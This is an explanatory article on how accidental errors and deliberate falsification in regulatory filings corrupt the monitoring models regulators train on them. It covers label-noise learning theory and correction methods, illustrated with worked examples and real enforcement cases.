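# Learning from Mislabelled and Manipulated Regulatory Data

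## What regulatory records are and how they become wrong

Regulatory data are the records that a regulator or supervisor collects about those it oversees, such as filings, incident reports, inspection results and enforcement decisions. Agencies have long used these records to decide whom to examine, because no agency has the staff to examine everyone. A monitoring model is a statistical model, trained on past regulatory data, that automates part of this decision by flagging likely violations or ranking firms for inspection. For instance, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission apply machine-learning algorithms to company filings to find outliers, according to *The case for placing AI at the heart of digitally robust financial regulation* (Barefoot, 2022).

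A model trained on regulatory records also learns from the errors in them. Many of these errors are accidental, but others are deliberate, made by firms that benefit from false records. A method that works well on accidental errors can fail badly on deliberate ones.

### From filings to inspections

The clearest description of how reports lead to inspections comes from a finance working paper, *Data-Driven Supervision and the Reduction of Supervisory Burden* (Gentilini, 2026). Gentilini is based at Luxembourg's financial supervisor but writes in a personal capacity. The paper calls the approach "monitor all, investigate few". A supervisor computes indicators from every firm's reports, such as the share of late or rejected filings, and adds them into a weighted score. Firms with high scores get an on-site inspection or some other immediate contact, firms in the middle get a closer desk review,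 and the rest stay under automated monitoring.

Regulators can use reported data to choose which sites to inspect without machine learning. *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) is the main planned inspection programme outside construction at OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. Employers submit a yearly summary of injuries and illnesses, and OSHA then applies a fixed rule, listing the sites whose rate of serious cases exceeds a cut-off. With a monitoring model, an algorithm instead works out the rule from past cases, so errors in those cases become part of the rule.

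It therefore matters who wrote each field. The reporter, the firm or person that supplies a record about itself, writes most fields, including revenue, injuries and crashes. An auditor may have signed off some figures, but the reporter usually pays the auditor. An inspector writes up the findings of a visit. A court writes a judgment, often years later and only for the few cases that reach it. From reporter to court, the writers tend to have less to gain from a particular answer, and the records become much scarcer.

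A public score can combine records from several sources, including the institution being rated. LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for nursing-home residents, explains that the US government's nursing-home ratings draw on health inspections, staffing data, billing claims, and resident assessments that the home itself completes. Readers see a single number and cannot tell how much of it is based on information the home supplied.

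### Labels, features and two kinds of supervision

Supervisory data are data that a supervisor collects. Supervised learning, despite the similar name, is an unrelated term for a technique in which a model learns from labelled examples, regardless of who collected them or why. The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict, here "breach" or "compliant". The features are the other recorded facts the model uses to predict the label, here the firm's size, its sector, its injury rate and how often it filed late.

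During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as it can to the labels on the training examples. The developers then check the finished model on a test set of labelled examples held back from training. Once in use, the model scores new filings that have no labels yet. No step in this procedure checks whether the labels are correct. If the test set comes from the same faulty records as the training set, a high test score shows only that the model agrees with those records.

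Label noise usually means wrong labels that arise without any intent to mislead the learner, such as those caused by a typing error or a careless inspector. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, classifies deliberate attacks by the stage at which they occur. In data poisoning, someone inserts or alters training records to change what the model learns. If the attacker can change only the labels, its glossary calls this label flipping. In evasion, someone shapes a new record so that an already trained model misjudges it.

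The taxonomy is about attacks, so it sensibly excludes accidental flaws. But a regulator's database holds typing errors and lies in the same column, usually with no mark to tell them apart. The term "manipulated record" covers any record whose label or features somebody deliberately falsified, whether or not that person knew about any model.

### How records go wrong

A clerical error can affect nearly all of a firm's records. Sigma Broking, a London firm, set up its transaction-reporting system incorrectly and did not fix it for five years. The result was 924,584 incomplete or inaccurate transaction reports, close to 100% of the firm's reportable trades, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's notice in the case (FCA, 2025). The trades were real, but the reports had incorrect features. Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) caution in *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World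 Bank paper, that poor data quality need not mean that anyone misreported on purpose. They list mundane causes: no reporting standard, no team in charge of data, and supervisors who still collect returns by email.

Sigma also corrected its records late. It had resubmitted the faulty reports by 5 February 2025, so two versions of the same trades have existed, and a model's training data depend on when they were extracted. A model trained in 2022 would have learned from the faulty version, while a test set drawn today would contain the corrected one. According to the FCA, Sigma first told it that about 984,000 reports were wrong, then settled on the lower figure a year later. These corrections changed the features in the data, but a correction can also change the label, as when an appeal court overturns a finding of breach.

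An ambiguous definition can produce a wrong record even when nobody makes a mistake. OSHA collects injury data by "establishment", and its directive explains what an inspector should do when the establishment turns out to be an office. The injuries in the summary may have happened at a different site, which the inspector must then identify. Landscaping firms have no permanent worksites, so the inspection list normally shows only their head office. In such cases, the record's features describe one place and its address is for another. A worksite can also have no record of its own because the employer entered its injuries in another site's log.

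Definitions also change. California DMV (2025) proposed to align the state's self-driving-vehicle terms with those of the engineering body SAE International for clarity. If a change of wording alters what a category includes, filings from before and after the change count different things under the same heading.

Records are also wrong when a violation goes undetected. Sigma's misreporting was itself a breach of its legal duty. It began in December 2018, and the regulator raised it with the firm in May 2023. A table of compliant and non-compliant firms compiled in 2021 would presumably have listed Sigma as compliant on transaction reporting. In such a case the features may be accurate, but the label is still wrong. Nobody can directly count how often this happens. Barefoot cites a United Nations estimate that the authorities catch less than 1% of financial crime. The estimate is necessarily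 rough, but even if it is off by a factor of ten, most real offenders are still labelled compliant.

When a required report is never filed, the data contains no record of the event. US home health agencies must complete an assessment when a patient goes into hospital. The inspector general of the US health department searched hospital billing data for patients who had suffered a fall with major injury, then looked for the matching assessments. There was no assessment for 5,757 falls, 13% of the total, the trade publisher AAPC reported. A training set built from assessments would omit those falls, and inspecting its rows would not reveal the gap.

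More often, the assessment existed but left out the fall, as happened with 55% of the falls in the home-health study. A later HHS OIG study, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, found the same pattern in nursing homes, which left nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls out of their assessments, according to LTCCC (2025). In these cases the record exists but has a false feature, or a false label if the model's task is to predict falls. HHS OIG observes that homes may have a disincentive to report events that lower their published scores, but the totals don't show which omissions were deliberate.

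A deliberately false record can have every field filled in and most of them correct. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a San Francisco company, ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise's report to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, described the crash but omitted the dragging. The company later admitted to providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

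The falsehood damaged the features, specifically the account of what happened after impact. Any label derived from that account, such as "serious" or "minor", would also have been wrong. Cruise gave the regulator a copy of the video on the day it filed the report, but left the written account uncorrected in a follow-up ten days after the crash. A model trained on the written reports would have learned from the falsehood, even though the agency had video of what happened.

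### Why a lie to an inspector reaches the next model

Gentilini writes all this as one equation, Y = f(X; θ) + ε. X is the true state of the supervised firms, f is the reporting framework with its institutional details θ, Y is what the supervisor receives, and ε is measurement error, such as missing values, misclassification, stale timestamps and inconsistent identifiers. Sigma's faulty set-up fits that list easily, but Cruise's omission fits it less well because the size of the error depended on the truth. Cruise would have had nothing to leave out if the car had not dragged anyone.

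A firm that under-reports its injuries to stay off an inspection list drawn up by a model is attempting evasion. It is probably not attempting data poisoning in the strict sense, since it has no interest in what a future model learns. But if the evasion works, no inspector visits to record a breach, and the agency archives the filing as compliant. When the agency retrains its model on the archive the next year, the filing becomes a training example that pairs the characteristics of a violator with the label "compliant". The new model then gives somewhat lower risk scores to similar firms, including some violators that reported truthfully.

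Vassilev and colleagues treat control of the training data and control of a deployed model's inputs as separate capabilities, and note that only backdoor attacks (in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and uses it later) require both. A reporter gets both from one filing if the agency retrains its model on the filings it receives. The reporter doesn't need to break into any system or intend to affect the training.

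The inspector general did not study a learned model, but the nursing-home figures suggest how this could happen. For-profit homes, chains and larger homes failed to report falls most often. A model trained to predict falls from the homes' own assessments would learn from data with too few falls at these homes, and would score them as safer than they are. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were also the least likely to report the falls that the inspector general traced.

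Correcting wrong records requires information from outside the reports. A verified record is one for which an independent check has established the truth. A random audit sample is a set of verified records that the agency chose at random rather than on suspicion. OSHA does something similar when it inspects a random sample of sites that reported low injury rates, to see whether their data are reliable. It also inspects a random sample of employers that sent no data, so that employers can't avoid inspection by not reporting.

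### Ten thousand filings, corrupted twice

An invented example shows the difference between accidental and deliberate errors in numbers. A regulator holds 10,000 filings, of which 1,000 are true breaches. One high-risk sector accounts for 800 of the filings and 600 of the breaches. The other 9,200 filings contain the remaining 400 breaches.

In the random version, each label has a 5% chance of being flipped, regardless of the filing's content or sender, so about 500 labels are wrong. Because compliant filings outnumber breaches by nine to one, about 450 of these errors are compliant filings labelled "breach" and about 50 are breaches labelled "compliant". In the deliberate version, reporters in the high-risk sector conceal 500 of the sector's 600 breaches, so those filings are labelled "compliant". Every other label is correct.

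| | Filings | True breaches | Recorded breaches, random version (expected) | Recorded breaches, deliberate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk sector | 800 | 600 | 580 | 100 |
| All other filings | 9,200 | 400 | 820 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 500 |

The contamination fraction, the share of training records that are wrong or manipulated, is 5% in both versions. The random version loses one in twenty true breaches, while the deliberate version loses half of them, all from the place where breaches are most common. A data-quality report that gave only the contamination fraction would make the two datasets look equally good.

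Suppose a simple monitoring model uses only the sector and predicts a breach wherever more than half of the training filings were labelled as breaches. The true breach rate in the high-risk sector is 75%. Random flipping of labels lowers the recorded rate to 72.5%, so the model still flags the sector, but deliberate concealment lowers it to 12.5%, so the model flags nobody.

A regulator that only ranks sectors would still put this one above the rest, because its recorded rate of 12.5% is well above the 4.3% recorded everywhere else. This holds only if the model has no information besides the sector. If the 500 concealed filings share another feature, such as a parent company that owns all the firms behind them, a model with that feature can learn to put exactly those filings at the bottom of the list.

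## Random errors and chosen errors

In the example of 10,000 filings, the simple sector model still worked with about 500 random errors but failed with 500 deliberate ones. Since the 1980s, machine learning theorists have studied which wrong labels a learner can tolerate. They describe each source of error as a noise model, which specifies which records go wrong and how. These models range from mild ones, in which errors occur purely by chance, to harsh ones, in which an adversary reads the whole dataset before choosing which records to corrupt.

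### Labels flipped by a coin

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proposed the simplest model and illustrated it with a customs official who wants a rule for recognising smugglers by their visible traits. During training, the official searches every traveller, notes who is smuggling, and then chooses a rule. The official will tolerate a rule that misjudges up to a share ε of travellers (0.2 in the example), and accepts a chance of up to δ (0.02) that an unlucky training period yields a worse rule. A method that meets both targets for any mix of travellers is "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

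Inspectors sometimes miss a hidden stash or catch an innocent traveller whose luggage someone else has used. Under random classification noise, every label has the same probability η of being flipped, independently of the other labels and of the traveller's traits. The rate η must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels carry no information.

When some labels are wrong, there may be no rule that fits every record. The natural method is then to choose the candidate rule that matches the most training labels. This is called empirical risk minimisation, where a rule's risk is the share of records it misclassifies. The method works only if rules that fit the noisy labels well also have low true risk.

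Under random classification noise they do, and the proof takes two lines. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey chapter, sets it out as follows. Take a rule with true risk R. It disagrees with a recorded label either because the label is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or because the label is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability η(1 − R). Adding the two gives

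noisy risk = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a rule with lower true risk also has lower expected noisy risk. Noise still raises the apparent error of good rules and shrinks the differences between rules.

A rule that flags every filing in the high-risk sector has a true risk of 6%, because it wrongly flags 200 compliant filings there and misses 400 breaches elsewhere. A rule that flags nobody misses all 1,000 breaches, for a true risk of 10%. With 5% of labels flipped, the expected disagreement with the labels is 10.4% for the sector rule and 14% for the rule that flags nobody. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.6, but the sector rule still has the lower disagreement. At a noise rate of 45%, the gap would be only 0.4 points.

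### How many records the noise costs

A smaller gap takes more records to detect. Angluin and Laird proved that minimising disagreements meets the PAC targets if the number of records m satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, and one of them must match every true label. A learner who doesn't know η can use an upper bound on it in the formula.

By the risk identity, a perfect rule has noisy risk η, while a bad rule, meaning one with true risk of ε or more, has noisy risk of at least η + ε(1 − 2η). The learner will not pick a bad rule as long as every rule's observed disagreement rate is within half of that gap, ε(1 − 2η)/2, of its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent draws falls far from its expected value. For any one rule, the chance of a larger deviation is at most 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2).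 Setting this bound to δ/|H| keeps the total chance of failure across all the rules to at most δ, and solving for m gives the formula.

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 candidate rules and chooses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. At a noise rate of 5%, the formula gives 2,617 records. At 40%, it gives 52,984, about twenty times as many. Ten thousand records would be enough for any noise rate up to about 27%. The number of candidate rules matters much less. Raising it from a thousand to a million would increase the requirement at 5% noise only to 4,323 records. These numbers are conservative, since Laird also derived a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

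The learner can estimate the noise rate from the noisy data. A perfect rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the rate η, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates η. Angluin and Laird turn this into a procedure that guesses an upper bound of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing a larger sample each time, until some rule's disagreement rate falls safely below the guess. This also requires a perfect rule among the candidates. In the filings example, the best rule based on sector alone disagrees with 10.4% of the labels, so a regulator would estimate the noise rate at twice its real value. An overestimate only makes the regulator collect more data than necessary.

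Even with enough records, a computer may not be able to find the best rule in reasonable time. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest records is NP-hard, even when each rule only requires several yes-or-no conditions to hold together, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They avoided this problem by testing conditions one at a time instead of searching through whole rules.

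### Error rates that depend on the record

Inspectors probably miss real breaches more often than they report false ones. The class-conditional noise model allows for this with two error rates, η₊ for breaches recorded as compliant and η₋ for compliant filings recorded as breaches. Theorists usually require the two rates to sum to less than 1, so one of them can exceed 1/2.

Under this model, mislabelling can change the order of the rules. Repeating the two-case count for each class shows that each missed breach adds 1 − 2η₊ to a rule's expected number of disagreements, and each false alarm adds 1 − 2η₋. If the rates differ, the learner weights the two kinds of mistake differently.

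Suppose inspectors overlook half of all breaches at random and never accuse a compliant firm. In the filings example, this makes about 500 labels wrong, and the weight on a missed breach is zero. The sector rule now disagrees with about 700 labels, and the rule that flags nobody disagrees with about 500, so the learner picks the worse rule even though the errors are random.

A regulator who knows that inspectors miss half of all breaches can repair this damage. The recorded breach rates, 37.5% in the high-risk sector and about 2.2% elsewhere, are half the true rates, so the regulator can double them. This is the simplest case of correcting a model for known error rates. In the deliberate version, doubling the high-risk sector's recorded rate of 12.5% gives only 25%, while the true rate is 75%.

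Massart noise lets the error rate vary from record to record. Each record x has its own flip probability η(x), which stays below a fixed ceiling under 1/2. This suits cases near the line between breach and compliance, which are harder to judge than obvious ones. A rule's mistake on record x adds 1 − 2η(x) to its expected number of disagreements with the labels. This amount is always positive, so a perfect rule still has the fewest expected disagreements. But an imperfect rule can rank above a more accurate one, because mistakes on hard records add less to the count.

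Some guarantees under Massart noise are also weaker than they first look. Supervisors often use weighted scores with a cut-off, which mathematicians call halfspaces. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos developed a fast algorithm for these, which Diochnos describes as a major breakthrough. It limits the error to slightly more than the noise ceiling, but this error is measured against the noisy labels, while a regulator cares about error against the truth.

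The error rate has to be below 1/2 for each kind of record, not only on average. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of record, both truly positive. Kind a makes up 10% of the records and has an error rate of 60%, while kind b makes up 90% and has an error rate of 48%. The correct rule, which calls everything positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A wrong rule that calls only b positive disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore misjudges every record of kind a, even though the average error rate is below 1/2.

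In regulatory data, kind a would be any group of firms whose breaches the authorities miss more often than they catch. If the United Nations estimate for financial crime is roughly right, most financial offenders belong to such a group.

### An adversary who waits for a turn

Malicious classification noise adds a weak adversary. Each record is still selected with probability η, independently of its content, but the adversary chooses which label to report for each selected record and can base that decision on earlier records and choices. A corrupt clerk who handles a random 5% of the files would be in this position.

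Robert Sloan proved that a learner that minimises disagreements needs no more records against such an adversary than it needs when labels are flipped at random. His result holds under the same assumptions, that the set of candidate rules is finite and contains a perfect one.

Diochnos gives a short proof that starts with ordinary random noise, where every selected label flips. The adversary can only change this by restoring some of the true labels. Each restored label gives the perfect rule one fewer disagreement. It gives a bad rule either one fewer or one more, so the perfect rule's lead stays the same or grows by two. The adversary therefore does the most damage by flipping every selected label, which is the same as random noise. Diochnos admits that "malicious" seems a slightly paradoxical name for this.

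The guarantee in Sloan's theorem depends on the assumption that one of the candidate rules is perfect. No rule based on sector alone is perfect, so a corrupt clerk could mark breaches in the high-risk sector as compliant and leave its compliant filings unchanged. If the clerk handled 40% of the files, about 360 of the sector's 800 filings would still be labelled as breaches, which is less than half. Random flipping at 40% would leave 440, still a majority. At a rate of 5% the difference is small, with 570 labelled as breaches under the clerk and 580 under random flipping. Most real monitoring models are probably too crude to contain a perfect rule, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

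### False features as well as false labels

A reporter can falsify more than the label, as Cruise did when it left out of its crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In Leslie Valiant's malicious noise model, chance still determines which records the adversary controls, but the adversary can replace each of those records entirely. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the true labelling rule, the population of records and the learner's internal state. They argue that this worst-case assumption is reasonable even for accidental errors, because hardware faults may be rare but can corrupt data unpredictably.

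They proved that no learner can guarantee a true error below ε if the rate of malicious noise is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. Their proof used four kinds of record and drew positive and negative examples separately. Diochnos gives a simpler version that needs only two kinds.

Suppose a share ε of filings are unusual and the rest are ordinary. The ordinary filings are known to be compliant. The unusual ones are either all breaches or all compliant, and the learner has to find out which. A rule that gets the unusual filings wrong has an error of at least ε, which is too high.

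On every turn, the adversary submits an unusual filing with the wrong label. The learner then sees:

- an ordinary filing with its true label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε)
- an unusual filing with its true label, with probability (1 − η)ε
- an unusual filing with a false label, with probability η

The adversary wants the true and false labels on unusual filings to be equally common, which requires (1 − η)ε = η, or η = ε/(1 + ε). At that rate the data look the same whether the unusual filings are compliant or in breach, so no method can get the answer right in both cases. If the adversary has more turns than it needs, it can submit honest records on the spare ones and get the same result.

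A regulator who wants an error below 10% therefore cannot have a guarantee once malicious noise reaches 1/11, or about 9.1%. For an error below 1%, the limit is about 0.99%. Extra data cannot raise these limits, although enough of it can make up for random flipping even when the noise rate is close to 1/2.

The number of records a learner needs rises steeply just below the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that this number is on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ, where Δ is the distance below the limit and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. Cutting Δ to a tenth multiplies the first term by a hundred.

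The impossibility proof covers the worst case, in which the population has the right share of unusual filings and an adversary knows what they are. But according to Kearns and Li, minimising disagreements tolerates any rate of malicious noise below ε/4 given enough data, which is 2.5% for a 10% error target. Between 2.5% and 9.1%, this method has no such guarantee, although a better one might succeed.

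Kearns and Li's results also show a drawback of keeping records only of proven violations. If a method learns from positive examples alone and has only an upper bound on the noise rate, the limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies even to random mislabelling, for nearly all the kinds of rule they study. With examples of both breaches and compliance, the same methods can often tolerate random mislabelling at rates close to 1/2.

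Learning may also be hard when an adversary alters only the features. Sloan's (1992) *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* withdrew a claimed fast algorithm for learning certain logical rules under such attacks and left open whether one exists. The withdrawal doesn't affect the theorem about labels.

### An adversary who picks the records

A firm with a breach to hide knows which filing contains it, so it can falsify that filing instead of making errors at random. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) describes the closest model, called nasty noise. The adversary sees the complete sample, then chooses which records to replace, up to a fixed limit.

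Diochnos classes this as poisoning and reserves the word "noise" for processes in which the adversary does not choose which records it gets a chance to change. But the learner's result depends only on which records changed, so the mathematics also applies to a firm that only wants to avoid an inspection.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an adversary who picks which records to replace always has more power than one who replaces randomly selected records. According to Diochnos, the answer depends on whether a method must work for any population of records or is designed for a particular one.

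However, an adversary who chooses which filings to corrupt can severely damage a learner that minimises disagreements, even by changing only labels. The demonstration in Diochnos can be restated as a compliance checklist. Each filing answers n yes-or-no questions, with every pattern of answers equally likely, and the true label depends only on the number of yeses. The learner must choose one label for each possible number of yeses, so it takes the majority label among the filings with that number.

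The adversary can flip slightly more than ε/2 of the labels in the sample. It selects a group of totals that together cover just over ε of the filings, then flips slightly more than half of the labels at each total. The majority label at every selected total is now false, so the learner misjudges all the filings there and its true error is at least ε. The adversary needs to flip only about half of the labels at these totals because the remaining honest labels are in the minority and don't affect the learner's judgment.

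Because the set of rules is finite and contains a perfect one, the same learner would succeed at any noise rate below 1/2 under random flipping or against Sloan's weaker adversary. Here, with a tolerance of 10%, it fails at a budget just over 5%. The example is somewhat artificial because the checklist has to be long enough that no single total covers too many filings. With a budget of 6%, the proof needs about 1,600 questions.

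The sector model in the filings example is easier to break. On true labels, the sector rule has 400 fewer disagreements than the rule that flags nobody. Each concealed breach in the sector adds one disagreement to the sector rule and removes one from the other rule, so 200 concealments, or 2% of the dataset, eliminate the difference. The reporters in the example concealed 500 breaches, far more than they needed to.

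### The same filings under all six models

The table shows the expected counts when each model is applied to the 10,000 filings. In every row, about 500 filings are either wrong or open to the adversary. The monitoring model again uses only the sector.

| Noise model | What happens to the filings | Sector filings recorded as breaches | True error of the monitoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | Every label has a 5% chance of flipping | 580 of 800 | 6% |
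| Class-conditional | Inspectors miss half of all breaches, at random | 300 of 800 | 10% |
| Massart | Labels flip at 40% in the sector and about 2% elsewhere | 440 of 800 | 6% |
| Malicious classification | Chance selects 5% of filings, and the adversary hides the sector's breaches among them | 570 of 800 | 6% |
| Malicious, whole records | Chance selects 5% of filings, and the adversary replaces them with fake compliant filings from the sector | 570 of 1,260 | 10% |
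| Nasty, labels only | The adversary relabels 500 of the sector's breaches as compliant | 100 of 800 | 10% |

Here, a model with a 6% error flags the sector, catching 600 breaches and wrongly flagging 200 compliant filings. A model with a 10% error flags nobody and misses all 1,000 breaches, so it is useless for choosing whom to inspect, even though its error is only four percentage points higher.

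On held-back filings from the archive in the last row, the model that flags nobody would score 95%, and the rule that flags the sector would score 89%. A regulator who relied on those scores would choose the model that flags nobody, which is useless. A larger archive with the same pattern of concealment would only make that choice look more certain.

The outcome depends on where the errors fall. The Massart row has about as many wrong labels as the last row, and most of them are in the sector, but they affect breaches and compliant filings alike, so the majority label there stays the same. The adversary who replaces whole records cannot choose which originals disappear, but can put all the replacements in one sector, which is enough to change the majority. Class-conditional noise has the same effect without an adversary because it affects only breaches, most of which are in that sector.

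Errors also need to be independent, and accidental ones often are not. Sigma Broking's faulty set-up affected nearly all of its transaction reports. Suppose the firms behind the 500 concealed breaches had all used the same filing software, and a bug had recorded those breaches as compliant. The dataset would be identical to the one in the last row, even though nobody had lied. The sample bound does not cover this case, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that label errors are independent. Here one bug causes all 500 errors, and drawing more filings from the same software repeats the error instead of averaging it out.

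A regulator's archive will usually contain independent mistakes, faults shared across records, and deliberate lies. Scott Decatur proposed a hybrid model that comes closer to this mixture, in which some labels flip at random and an adversary replaces a smaller share of the records entirely. Diochnos knows of little comparable work on other combinations, so most real mixtures of error have no existing guarantee.

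## Correcting a model for known error rates

A regulator who knows how often labels are wrong can allow for it. The easiest thing to repair is the total number of breaches. Call the true breach rate π and the recorded breach rate q. As before, η₊ is the share of breaches recorded as compliant, and η₋ is the share of compliant filings recorded as breaches. The recorded breaches are the true ones that kept their label plus the compliant filings that got the wrong label, so

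q = (1 − η₊)π + η₋(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − η₋) / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

In the random version of the filings example, the recorded breach rate is 14% and both error rates are 5%. The formula gives (0.14 − 0.05)/0.90, or 10%, which is the true rate. It also works within each sector, correcting the breach rate from 72.5% to 75% in the high-risk sector and from 8.9% to 4.3% elsewhere. But the result will be wrong if the error rates are wrong. A regulator who assumed both were 8% would conclude that only 7.1% of filings were breaches.

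A monitoring model needs more than a corrected total, because it learns from individual filings. Methods for correcting it start from a noise transition matrix, T, which has one row for each true label and one column for each recorded label:

| True label | Recorded as breach | Recorded as compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 1 − η₊ | η₊ |
| Compliant | η₋ | 1 − η₋ |

Each row sums to 1. More labels, such as "serious", "minor" and "compliant", just make the matrix bigger. Using one matrix for the whole archive assumes class-conditional noise, which means that a breach's chance of being mislabelled does not depend on who filed it.

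### Backward correction

A training algorithm minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If a model gives a filing an 80% chance of being a breach, the loss is 0.223 if the label is "breach" and 1.609 if it is "compliant".

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced the loss with one that is right on average despite the flips. For a filing recorded as a breach, the corrected loss is

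[(1 − η₋) × (loss if breach) − η₊ × (loss if compliant)] / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

For a filing recorded as compliant, the two losses swap places and so do the two rates. With both rates at 5%, the corrected losses are 0.146 for "breach" and 1.686 for "compliant". If the filing is truly a breach, its label is right 95% of the time, so the expected corrected loss is 0.95 × 0.146 + 0.05 × 1.686 = 0.223, which equals the loss on the true label.

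Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of labels. They list the loss for each possible label and multiply the list by the inverse of T. They call this backward correction because it goes one step back through the noise.

The correction increases variance because it multiplies the gap between the two losses by 1/(1 − η₊ − η₋). At error rates of 5%, the gap grows from 1.386 to 1.540. At 45%, it grows to 13.863, and the corrected losses become −6.015 for "breach" and 7.848 for "compliant". For a true breach these still average 0.223, but the loss on any single filing is mostly noise. To estimate the average loss on such breaches as precisely as at 5%, the regulator would need about 420 times as many of them. When the two rates add up to 1, breaches and compliant filings get the label "breach" equally often,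 so the labels carry no information and T has no inverse.

Negative losses are also a practical problem because a flexible model can lower its corrected loss without limit by growing more confident in the recorded labels. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) left backward correction out of its main analysis because of this instability. Patrini and colleagues suggest blending T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which means assuming less noise than the estimates imply.

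### Forward correction

Forward correction changes the prediction instead of the loss. The model predicts the true label, and the training algorithm uses T to convert that prediction into a probability for each recorded label. For the filing with an 80% chance of being a breach, error rates of 5% give a 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% chance of the label "breach". The loss is then 0.261 if the label is "breach" and 1.470 if it is "compliant". This method doesn't require inverting T, and the loss never goes below zero.

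Patrini and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy and similar losses, the model that minimises the forward-corrected loss on noisy labels also minimises the ordinary loss on true labels. The result assumes unlimited data, a correct matrix of error rates and a sufficiently flexible model.

In the earlier example, where inspectors miss half of all breaches at random, a model trained without correction predicts the recorded breach rate of 37.5% for the high-risk sector and doesn't flag it. With forward correction, the model has to predict the true rate of 75%.

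The regulator could also keep the ordinary model and move its cut-off. According to Natarajan and colleagues' results, a filing is more likely than not to be a breach when its chance of being recorded as one exceeds (1 − η₊ + η₋)/2. Here the cut-off is 25%, and the chance for filings in the sector is well above that. If the two error rates are equal, the cut-off stays at 50%, which is why the sector model still worked without correction when labels were flipped at random.

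Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections on film reviews labelled positive or negative, the closest of their experiments to a monitoring model. They flipped 5% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other. A model trained without correction then classified 58.1% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 80.9% with forward correction and 82.1% with backward correction. Forward correction did better than backward in most of their other tests with heavy noise. They could use the exact matrix of error rates in these runs because they had added the errors themselves.

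Even an exact matrix may not be enough for a very flexible model. Feng and colleagues gave forward correction the true matrix on two standard image datasets and kept training. Accuracy rose to a peak, then fell until it was no better than with no correction. They attribute this to memorisation. If a network is large enough to fit every record separately, the forward-corrected loss on a filing recorded as a breach is lowest when the network predicts "breach" with certainty, so it fits the wrong labels as closely as the right ones. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) had already made much the same argument in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. Forward correction relies on averages over similar filings, so it probably suits a simple weighted score better than a large network trained to completion.

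### Where the error rates come from

The most direct way to estimate the error rates is from a set of verified records. The regulator counts how many verified breaches the archive had listed as compliant, and how many verified compliant filings it had listed as breaches. In the random version, an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen filings would find about 100 breaches, 5 of them mislabelled, and 900 compliant filings, 45 of them mislabelled. The estimate of η₊, the error rate for breaches, is less precise because it rests on only 100 filings.

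*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a way to estimate the matrix T when only a small set of records has clean labels. A model trained on that set predicts the true labels of the other records, and T is estimated as if those predictions were correct. Any mistakes the model makes therefore carry over into T.

Verified records may be more useful as training data than for measuring errors. Patrini and colleagues had a million clothing images with noisy labels and 50,000 with checked labels, which they used to work out T. Training on the million images gave 68.9% accuracy without correction and 69.8% with forward correction. Training on the 50,000 checked images alone gave 75.2%. The best result, 80.4%, came from training on the million images with forward correction and then continuing on the checked images.

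Without verified records, researchers look for anchor points, which are records that almost certainly belong to one class. If a filing is certainly a breach, its chance of being recorded as compliant is η₊ by definition. Patrini and colleagues' estimator first trains an ordinary model on the noisy labels. It then finds the filing with the highest predicted chance of being recorded as a breach, treats it as a certain breach, and copies its predicted probabilities into the breach row of T. It fills the compliant row the same way.

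This depends on the predicted probability for a single record, which is hard to estimate accurately. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that the best achievable error at a single point shrinks only as n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of records, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probability varies. With ten features and an α of 1, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many records, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

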